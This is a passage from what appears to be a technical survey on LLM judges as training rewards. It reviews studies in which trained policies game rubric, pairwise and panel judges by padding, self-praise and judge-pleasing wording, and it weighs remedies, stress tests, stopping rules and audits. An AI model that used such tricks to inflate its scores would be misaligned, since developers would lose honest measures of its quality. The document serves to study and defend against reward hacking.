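### Length and style control

Arena-Hard publishes scores with and without style control, which allows a direct test of that remedy on optimized text. The table shows the two Llama policies and two ordinary models.

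| Model | Creative writing: raw | Creative writing: controlled | Difficult questions: raw | Difficult questions: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, single-text judge | 85.6% | 89.6% | 34.4% | 39.1% |
| Llama, pairwise judge | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.2% | 86.2% |
| o3 | 89.3% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.6% | 78.6% | 61.9% | 60.6% |

The correction lowered the scores of the policy trained with the pairwise judge by 8 to 11 points, moving it from first place to second on both sets of prompts, and raised the other policy's scores by 4 to 5 points. Most of the advantage remained in both cases because the feature that misled the judge was neither length nor formatting. Neither policy was trained against a style-controlled score, so the test shows how the correction handles text optimized for an uncorrected judge.

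Attacking the benchmark's length correction more directly can raise scores even further. In 2024, researchers reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval by submitting the same irrelevant output for every instruction. Truncated responses had already exposed a smaller weakness in the regression used for this correction.

Length control is still useful when training has mainly made the texts longer. For example, the length penalty on HealthBench removed more than half of KMed-31B's apparent improvement from training. Developers can also build the correction into the reward. *ODIN* (2024) separates the effect of length from the rest of the reward during training. This should stop a policy from raising its reward by padding its answers, but the policy can still exploit every other bias.

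### Hidden authorship and rewording

None of these training experiments compared a judge that saw authorship labels with one that didn't. Liu and colleagues' judging prompts described every text as the output of an AI chatbot, so the labels gave no text an advantage over another. The policies still learned to mislead the judge, so uniform labels offer no general protection against optimization.

A neutral filename should keep its limited benefit when texts are optimized against the judge. A writing model can't change the filename if the evaluator's script sets it, but it can put information about the author or the quality of the work into the text. Wang and colleagues' runs with a bonus for self-praise show that training will produce such statements if they raise the reward. A script that deletes names and metadata will not catch them, so the judge or a person has to check the text.

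Rewriting both texts with a third model might remove some optimized wording, though this is an inference from how the remedy works, not a test result. It would probably help most if used only at the final evaluation. If it is part of the training loop, training will reward the policy for features that survive rewriting, such as claims that the judge tends to believe. Replacing a few words is even less likely to help, since a feature spread across the whole text would remain.

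### Rubrics and warnings

Developers now use rubrics widely as training rewards, so there is more evidence about them than about the other remedies. A rubric score can become misleading because the judge applies the criteria badly or because the criteria leave out part of what makes an answer good.

#### Errors in applying the criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with rubric scores as the reward. The judge was either GPT-4o mini or the more expensive GPT-OSS 120B. GPT-4o mini agreed with a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical and 76% of scientific criteria, while GPT-OSS 120B agreed with the panel on 92% of the criteria in each field. The panel was not used in training.

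Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

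With the weaker judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on the medical questions. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

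The stronger judge made about one seventh as many of these errors, but they were of the same kinds. In 36% of the cases, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it credited something the answer had only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. Criteria that each ask for one explicit item should reduce the first kind of error, although the study did not test this.

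#### Gaps in the criteria

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS 120B. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

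On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model's answers as more complete (+1.07 points) but less concise (−2.91), less relevant (−1.10), less accurate (−0.85) and lower in overall quality (−1.02). About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. The model could therefore raise its score by adding material, and its answers grew much longer and contained more false claims.

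The judges that preferred the original answers were also language models, but such judges usually favour longer text, so their preference for the shorter originals is fairly convincing. The study ran each configuration only once, and its evidence that the balance of criteria caused the decline is correlational.

A rubric used to compare human and machine text may reward inclusiveness. A person who leaves out a minor point for clarity gets no credit for doing so, while an optimized machine text can mention every point in the rubric. Criteria that penalize errors and irrelevant material would reduce this advantage, but they need careful checking because judges were also more lenient towards their own text on negative criteria.

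#### Changing the criteria during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a rubric harder to exploit by leaving out a random part of it at each training step. They scored all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. They used the full rubric for the final evaluation.

The argument for dropout is that it makes narrow gains less reliable. Let u be a response's lead over its group under the full rubric, f the share of criteria dropped, w_k the weight of criterion k, and δ_k the response's result on that criterion minus the group's average. If each criterion drops out independently, then over many random selections

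average lead = (1 − f) · u

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) · Σ w_k² δ_k²

With half the criteria dropped, a six-point lead becomes three points on average, whatever its source. The standard deviation is 3 points if the whole lead comes from one criterion, but only 1.2 if six criteria contribute one point each. A broad improvement therefore gives a steadier signal than a trick that satisfies a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and do not claim to have proved it.

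They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger held-out judge. The table gives the held-out judge's scores for the 8B model.

| Share of criteria dropped | HealthBench Hard: peak | HealthBench Hard: late average | ResearchQA: peak | ResearchQA: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
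| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The late average covers steps 400 to 600. Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were similar, so a developer who uses a held-out judge to stop training at the peak would gain much less from dropout. On the medical task, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than no dropout.

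Repeated criteria weaken the method because when one is dropped, a near-copy can still reward the same shortcut. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping such criteria as a group raised the held-out judge's scores further at every model size. Late in training, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses produced a lower average score than ordinary training.

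*RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing a rubric's defects before training, because methods such as dropout leave those defects in place. The two approaches can be combined.

#### Warning or restructuring the judge's task

Liu and colleagues prompted their judges to check for text designed to win a high score and to rate it very poorly. After finding that the policies had still misled the gold-standard judge, the researchers changed the prompt's format and content to target the policies' specific strategy and added rules to the system prompt, but the judge still failed to detect the strategy. Their non-reasoning judge with detailed rubrics also failed, although the rubrics raised its agreement on ordinary texts.

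*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) changes the task more fundamentally. One policy plays two roles that argue before a weaker, fixed judge, and the verdict is used to train both. The study reports that debate reduces reward hacking, measured as a decline in the judge's ability to recognize correct answers. A program could check the answers to the study's questions, so the result may not extend to essays, where an opponent can't point to a definite mistake.

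### Panels as training rewards

Researchers began testing ensembles of reward models as a defence against over-optimization well before rubrics became common. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives its conclusion in its title. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) is more cautious, and its subtitle states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

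A more recent experiment supports the cautious view. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems without showing the judge the correct answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to "yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" about each solution. When the policy served as its own judge, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising.

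They then averaged the rewards from a panel of four models from different families: the policy itself, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training as before. The policy had learned forms of reasoning that most of the panel accepted even when the answer was wrong.

Averaging logarithms is already stricter than averaging probabilities. If three judges give a solution a 99% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, averaging the probabilities gives about 75%, while averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 31%. One very low score lowers the reward a great deal, so the collapse suggests that such scores had become rare.

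Averaging scores across a panel gives weaknesses that the judges share more weight than those of a single judge. Suppose one feature adds 3 points to the score from one judge on a panel of four, and another adds 1 point to the score from every judge. The first raises the average by 0.75 points and the second by 1 point, so training favours the second. Judges largely share the preference for machine-written text, so a panel reward could direct more of the optimization towards it. Requiring every judge to approve would not help either, because they all favour the same feature.

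This experiment used a panel of fairly small models, and the task was mathematics rather than writing. Stronger judges whose errors are less similar might hold up longer under optimization. Panels can also be used more safely to check the result, as in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, where the policy never received the panel's scores.

### Calibration with human ratings

Optimization changes the judge's error rates, which error-rate correction assumes to be constant. Suppose a judge agreed with people in 80% of ordinary pairs, whichever text was better. After training, it still picks the machine text in 80% of the pairs where people prefer that text, but now also picks it in 80% of the pairs where people prefer the human one. If people prefer the machine text in 30% of the new pairs, the judge will pick it in 80% of all pairs. The old error rates then give

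corrected rate = (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 100%

The correction increases the overestimate of the rate from 50 points to 70. CaLLM's group corrections have the same weakness because it learned them from texts that did not yet contain the optimized features.

New human ratings solve the problem for a single evaluation. If people rate a random sample of 300 optimized pairs, their choices alone estimate the rate with a margin of error of about 5 points. Prediction-powered inference remains valid, but the judge's verdicts may no longer make the estimate more precise. The ratings go out of date as soon as the policy trains further.

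Another remedy is to use trusted information during training. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answer in 10% of the training prompts, the policy's accuracy stayed stable. At 1%, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse. This is the most encouraging result for a small amount of outside evidence, and it suggests that mixing a few human ratings into the reward might also help.

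That remains a guess for writing, because human ratings of prose are noisy and can themselves favour polish, whereas a mathematics problem has one correct answer. The policy also judged its own outputs in this experiment, so training may have changed how it judged as well as how it wrote. A separate judge with fixed weights might respond differently.

### Fine-tuned judges

All the trained judges in the study by Liu and colleagues were fine-tuned models, and several agreed closely with their teacher on ordinary texts. In the results the study examined closely, none of them led to a policy that remained both highly rated and useful. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples is therefore a weak defence against reinforcement learning, although fine-tuned judges did better on ordinary texts than judges without fine-tuning. The counterexample experiments in the previous section measured bias on fixed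 test sets, so they provide little evidence of how those judges would behave as rewards.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the problem to distribution shift. As training changes the policy, its texts become less like the texts the judge was trained on. A developer can respond by updating the judge as well.

#### Training on adversarial examples

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained a reward model on additional texts designed to expose its errors. In reinforcement learning, policies trained with this model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one, and their outputs grew little in length. The main benefit was the longer period of improvement, since the best quality they reached was only slightly higher.

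*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained with its adversarially trained reward models won significantly more comparisons than those trained with the original reward model, and stayed closer to the model they started from. A language model judged these comparisons, so it is unclear whether people would agree.

#### Retraining during optimization

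A developer can also retrain the judge repeatedly on the policy's latest texts. The survey warns that updating both models is not enough, because they can converge on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. It also cites evidence that a system that produces its own reward signal still needs human preference data.

One experiment of this kind used the difference between human and machine work directly. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) trained a program to distinguish chord sequences in a dataset from those that the policy generated, and updated it throughout training. The policy received an extra reward when its music resembled the dataset:

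extra reward = −log(1 − D)

where D is the program's estimate that the sequence came from the dataset. A similar reward could discourage a writing model from exaggerating machine-like features. But music is a very different task, and text that resembles human writing is not necessarily good. If the program learns too fast, it can also reject everything the policy produces and give it no useful signal.

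#### Limiting how far the policy moves

Developers can instead restrain the policy, usually with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's word choices become less like the original model's. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with their largest non-reasoning judge, and reward hacking occurred at all four.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) had better results on school mathematics with a 1.5B judge. Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply after the policy's accuracy had peaked. A KL penalty prevented most of this, and a penalty on sudden changes in the training signal led to higher final accuracy. The two studies used different tasks, judges and policies, so a KL penalty may be worth trying, but a developer can't rely on it.

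### Human text under optimization

The experiments on rewards for writing, medicine and science all compared machine texts with other machine texts or scored each text on its own. None measured how often the judge prefers an optimized machine text to a human text that people consider equally good. The experiments therefore show how well a remedy resists exploitation in general, and any conclusion about the preference for machine-written text is an inference.

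The peer-review simulation by Li and colleagues comes closest to testing optimization against the judge. Papers were revised until they all passed, and the machine-written ones needed fewer rounds than the human-written ones. The optimization pressure was mild, and the study had no human ratings of the revised papers, so some of the difference may reflect real improvements.

The gap is likely to widen under stronger optimization pressure. Suppose a judge picks the machine text in 70% of pairs of equal quality, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.85. If training adds another 1.5 to the log-odds through features that don't improve the text, the judge will pick the machine text in 91% of those pairs. Human writers have no comparable training, so the shift benefits only the machine text. A remedy that cut the original 70% to 50% but had no effect on the new features would still leave the machine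 text winning 82% of the pairs.

The table summarizes the evidence. Each confidence level applies to the stated result. In every row, confidence is lower for comparisons between human and machine text.

| Remedy | Strongest pressure tested | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and style control | Reinforcement learning, with the correction applied afterwards | Misleading policies kept most of their advantage | Moderate: one study with two policies |
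| Hidden authorship | None | Should remove the effect of labels but not of optimized wording | Low: inferred |
| Rewording by a third model | None | May remove some optimized wording if it is not part of training | Low: inferred |
| Warnings in the judge's prompt | Reinforcement learning | The judge failed to detect misleading text | Moderate: one study |
| Rubrics | Reinforcement learning | Rubric scores rose while broader quality fell | High: several studies, though few human ratings |
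| Stronger judge for the rubric | Reinforcement learning | Far fewer false credits, but gaps in the criteria remained | Moderate: one study, two subjects |
| Random omission of criteria | Reinforcement learning | Slower decline, similar peak | Moderate: two tasks, three model sizes |
| Panel as the reward | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | Smoother reward, same late collapse | Moderate for mathematics, low for writing |
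| Calibration on older human ratings | None | Can make the estimate worse when the judge's errors change | High for the arithmetic, untested in training |
| Correct answers in some prompts | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | Largely prevented the collapse | Moderate for mathematics, low for writing |
| Fine-tuned judge with fixed weights | Reinforcement learning | Policies exploited it, and some also misled its teacher | High: many judges in one study |
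| Judge trained on adversarial examples | Reinforcement learning | Two to three times as many useful steps, slightly better peak | Moderate: little evidence from human raters |

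## Testing and monitoring a judge under optimization

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that exploitation depended less on a judge's accuracy than on the product of two rates: how often the judge accepted a particular kind of bad answer, and how often the untrained policy produced it. When the judge used for evaluation is also an optimization target, the evaluator therefore has to test it under optimization and needs evidence that plays no part in the optimization.

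### Evidence to keep out of the optimization

Before optimization starts, the evaluator should set aside a held-out judge and arrange for blind human ratings on a new sample of prompts at each check. The held-out judge should come from a developer that did not supply the training judge, the labels it learned from, or the writing model. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise uses its evaluation judges only at evaluation time.

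Neither source should be used to choose prompts, drafts or training settings, because that makes it part of the optimization. Ratings already used to adjust the judge's prompt aren't fresh evidence either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned on 15 code directories agreed with people 80% of the time on those directories, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

### The best-of-n stress test

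Best-of-n selection is a cheap way to put a judge under pressure, because it needs no training.

1. Collect several hundred prompts, each with a human-written text of the kind under evaluation.
2. Have the writing model produce 64 drafts for each prompt, and have the training judge score them all.
3. For n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, take the draft with the highest score among n.
4. Have the training judge, the held-out judge and blind raters compare each chosen draft with the human text.
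5. Plot the three win rates against n on one chart.

The same 64 drafts can be used for every n. The draft ranked k-th from the bottom is the best of a random group of n with probability C(k−1, n−1)/C(64, n), where C is the number of combinations. Weighting each draft by this probability gives a steadier estimate than drawing one group at random. Human ratings cost more, so raters can judge only the drafts chosen at n = 1, 4, 16 and 64.

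The usual measure of pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far selection has moved the output away from what the model ordinarily writes. For best-of-n it is approximately

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat.

| n | Divergence (nats) | Highest possible win rate against a single draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
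| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 89% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 97% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

Researchers long treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is an upper bound, and a loose one when drafts repeat. A model with only two equally likely answers never moves more than 0.69 nats, however large n is. Long texts rarely repeat word for word, so the formula is usually close for them. The last column shows their limit on the win rate against an ordinary draft by the same model, n/(n + 1). A consistent judge that gives no ties will reach this limit by its own scores even if its preferences are poor, so the test needs the other two curves.

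#### Ranking drafts of the same prompt

Selection depends on whether the judge can rank drafts of one prompt, and overall agreement with a reference can hide a weakness there. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from some prompts having better answers than others. The useful measure is

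recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

Recovery was 21%, and the judge gave both answers the same score in two thirds of pairs. In a separate best-of-2 test, asking for pairwise choices raised recovery from 21% to 61%, although some pairs included an obviously bad answer. All the answers were machine-written, and Landesberg took the reference scores from an existing dataset without rechecking them. An evaluator should report the within-prompt correlation and the share of ties, and resample whole prompts when computing a confidence interval.

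### Over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave these curves their standard form. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its verdicts and served as the judges under attack. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain R in the larger model's score followed

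best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here α is mainly the early rate of improvement and β describes how quickly the improvement wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

With α = 1 and β = 0.3, the best-of-n curve peaks at 2.8 nats (about n = 43), so the stress test will show the decline. With β = 0.2, the curve peaks at 6.25 nats (about n = 1,400), so quality is still rising at n = 64. So even if quality hasn't started to fall by n = 64, it may still fall under stronger optimization. The test can still catch weak judges. In a similar test with 300 prompts, *APLOT* (2025) reports that the curves for several reward models levelled off or declined beyond 2 nats (about n = 19).

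The divergence at which quality peaks doesn't carry over from best-of-n to reinforcement learning, which uses far more divergence for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted quality against the judge's own score instead, the two methods looked more alike. As a rough guide, if human ratings stop improving once best-of-n selection has raised the judge's score by two points, a training run that raises it by four is suspect.

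The shape of the human curve also helps to diagnose the error. If the judge's error is noise unrelated to quality, as in the earlier example of 16 drafts, quality makes up a fixed share of the gain in score:

share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

This share stays the same at every n, so quality keeps rising. A share that shrinks as n grows suggests a worse problem, such as the judge rewarding a feature far beyond the level at which it is useful.

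#### What later work changed

Later studies extended the curves to other methods and questioned how widely they apply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length during training did not reduce the over-optimization. The study used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, so the result shares GPT-4's biases.

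Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data behind the judge. In their theory, the achievable gain grows in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence that the developer allows. Beyond roughly log M, extra divergence brings no further gain and risks over-optimization. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 only about doubles log M, so 500 times the data justifies about twice the divergence. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people fit this slow growth well. They don't settle its exact form, since log M fit almost as well as its square root for the smallest judges. The rule also gives no number for a commercial judge whose training data is unknown.

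It may be possible to forecast the start of the curve before optimizing anything. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use texts that several people have rated to estimate

human gain = A·√K + B·K

The predicted gain in quality has the same shape as Gao's best-of-n curve, with A multiplying the square root of the KL divergence and B correcting for the curve's bend. A is √2 times the correlation between the judge's scores and human-rated quality, times the standard deviation of quality. With a correlation of 0.5, A is 0.71 standard deviations, so a divergence of 0.1 nats should bring a gain of about 0.22 standard deviations before the correction. The forecasts beat simpler ones on held-out texts, but Choi and colleagues checked them only up to 0.1 nats, and best-of-2 already reaches 0.19 nats. In a small training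 experiment, the gain was about half the ideal gain at the same divergence. The method can show whether light selection on the judge's scores is worthwhile, but it can't replace the stress test.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points to theoretical work in which quality does not always rise and then fall under optimization. It can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Wahi's working sign of over-optimization is a judge's score that rises while an independent measure of quality falls. The score can also rise while quality stays the same. In one case of prompt tuning, a new prompt that copied the judge's preferred vocabulary raised a pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The judge's score and the independent measure are therefore best reported separately, since a combined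 figure would hide the difference.

### Reading the three scores

Suppose a developer trains a policy in three rounds and measures its win rate against human-written text after each one.

| Round | Training judge | Held-out judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 57% | 55% |
| 2 | 70% | 63% | 57% |
| 3 | 80% | 68% | 56% |

The win rate rose by 30 points under the training judge, 18 under the held-out judge and 6 under human evaluation. Of the 30 points, 12 appeared only with the training judge, and another 12 appeared with both judges but not with people. The human gain was half the training judge's gain in the first round and a fifth of it in the second. In the third round, the human win rate fell slightly.

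#### How sample size limits the reading

With 300 human ratings before training and 300 after, the 6-point gain measured by human raters has a margin of error of 8 points, so its 95% interval runs from −2 to 14. Even 14 points is less than half of the 30-point gain measured by the training judge. If the judge has rated enough pairs for its own error to be small, the human ratings show that most of the apparent progress is false, but not whether the texts improved at all.

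Detecting a true gain of 6 points with 80% probability takes about 1,080 ratings at each of the two checks. Raters can instead directly compare the old and new texts for the same prompt. If people pick the new text in 56% of those pairs, about 540 ratings in total give the same probability of detecting the improvement. Direct comparison doesn't show how the new texts fare against human writing, so the evaluator still needs some ratings against human writing as well.

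#### A stopping rule

A developer who decides when to stop after seeing the results will be tempted to wait for a better one. The rule should be in writing before the first round. One workable version is:

1. Check after every round, or after every doubling of n, with 1,000 fresh human ratings.
2. Stop if the training judge's win rate has risen by at least 5 points since the last check and the human win rate has not risen. Stop also if the held-out judge's win rate has clearly fallen.
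3. Return to the earliest version whose human win rate is not clearly below the best one.
4. Measure that version again on new prompts before publishing its result.

In the example, the developer follows the rule and stops training after round 3. The best human win rate is 57%, in round 2. Dividing the usual 5% error rate among three comparisons gives a margin of 5.3 points. Round 0, the untrained version, is 7 points behind and is excluded, but round 1 is only 2 points behind, so the developer keeps round 1. With 300 ratings per check, the margin would be almost 10 points. Round 0 would then qualify too, and the developer would have to discard all of the training.

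The rule will sometimes stop too early. Sampling error will hide a true gain of 2 points in a round nearly one time in five, but a developer loses little by giving up such a small gain. The fourth step guards against the opposite error, since the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same "winner's curse" in best-of-n and offers HedgeTune, a method for finding the n at which true reward peaks, though it also needs a trustworthy measure of the true reward.

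### When the held-out judge is wrong too

The held-out judge can overrate the same texts as the training judge. This happened when a policy that Liu and colleagues trained against one small judge also earned high scores from larger judges of other families. Comparing the two judges shows only the preferences that are unique to the training judge, because a shared preference cancels out, as it does in a panel's consensus. Only the human ratings can show a shared preference, as they did for 12 of the 30 points in the example.

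A fall in the held-out judge's score is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a rise is only weak evidence of improvement, especially when comparing the policy's output with human text. The held-out judge is most useful between human checks, when it can score every saved version of the policy at low cost and help identify where human ratings are most needed.

### Repeat audits

An audit repeats the baseline measurement on matched pairs of human and machine text. It reports the raw gap, the quality-adjusted gap, and the judge's accuracy both when the human text is better and when the machine text is better. An audit is due after each training round and each change to the judge, including changes to its prompt or settings.

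Each audit needs two sets of pairs. The frozen set keeps the texts and human choices from the first audit. The current set uses machine texts from the latest version of the policy and new human ratings. Comparing the judge's results on the two sets shows whether the judge or the texts have changed.

| Gap on frozen pairs | Gap on current pairs | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No relevant change | Continue |
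| Same | Wider | The policy's texts have changed to suit the judge | Apply the stopping rule and collect new calibration ratings |
| Different | Different | The judge has changed, and the texts may have too | Run the old judge on the current pairs to separate the two |

*Who Drifted* (2026) addresses the same problem with anytime-valid tests, which keep their false-alarm rate below a set limit no matter how often someone checks the data. These tests suit an evaluator who monitors a judge continuously, because an ordinary test repeated every day will eventually raise a false alarm.

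#### New versions of the judge

Even a minor update can change a judge greatly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 on the same research proposals. The update replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, and the new version gave a single score to 93% of the proposals. Two random selections of 30% would differ in 70% of their members, so the two versions agreed only slightly more than by chance.

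*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, tested five version changes and could not show that the judge's agreement scores stayed equivalent after any of them. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6. A newer version is not necessarily more accurate, either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax models.

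A commercial provider can also change the model behind a fixed name. The evaluator should request a dated version or, if none exists, run the frozen pairs at regular intervals. If the judge changes during a project, the evaluator should not plot the old and new scores on the same curve unless both versions have scored the same texts.

#### Signs of failure

Several signs can appear before the human win rate falls:

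- The training judge's score climbs faster than the held-out judge's.
- The judge gives most texts the same score, often the highest one.
- The texts become longer or more alike, or begin to praise themselves.
- The judge's accuracy drops on pairs where people prefer the human text but holds steady on the rest, which widens the quality-adjusted gap.
- Raters find more bad texts among those that the judge scores above the untrained policy's.

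*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* measures the last sign as a rate. Among the outputs that the training reward scores above the original model's, it calculates the share that a separate judge labels as reward hacking. People should also label a sample, since the separate judge may miss the same faults as the training reward.

None of these signs proves that the judge is failing, so a person should read a few dozen of the highest-scoring texts whenever a sign appears and at the end of each round.

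### What to record in a published result

A reader can't interpret a win rate without knowing how hard someone optimized for it. A published result should include:

- the exact version, prompt and settings of the training judge and the held-out judge, with the dates of use
- the method of optimization, the number of drafts or training steps, and the number of prompts or versions tried and discarded
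- the divergence from the original model, where the developer can estimate it
- the win rates from the training judge, the held-out judge and people, each with its sample size and interval
- how the evaluator recruited the raters, what they saw and how often they agreed
- the raw and quality-adjusted gaps on matched pairs before and after optimization
- the stopping rule, the date of its adoption and the check at which it took effect
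- any occasion on which the held-out judge or the human ratings influenced a choice

Publishing the frozen pairs would let others repeat the audit, but developers may train later models on them. The evaluator can release part of the set and keep the rest private for future checks.
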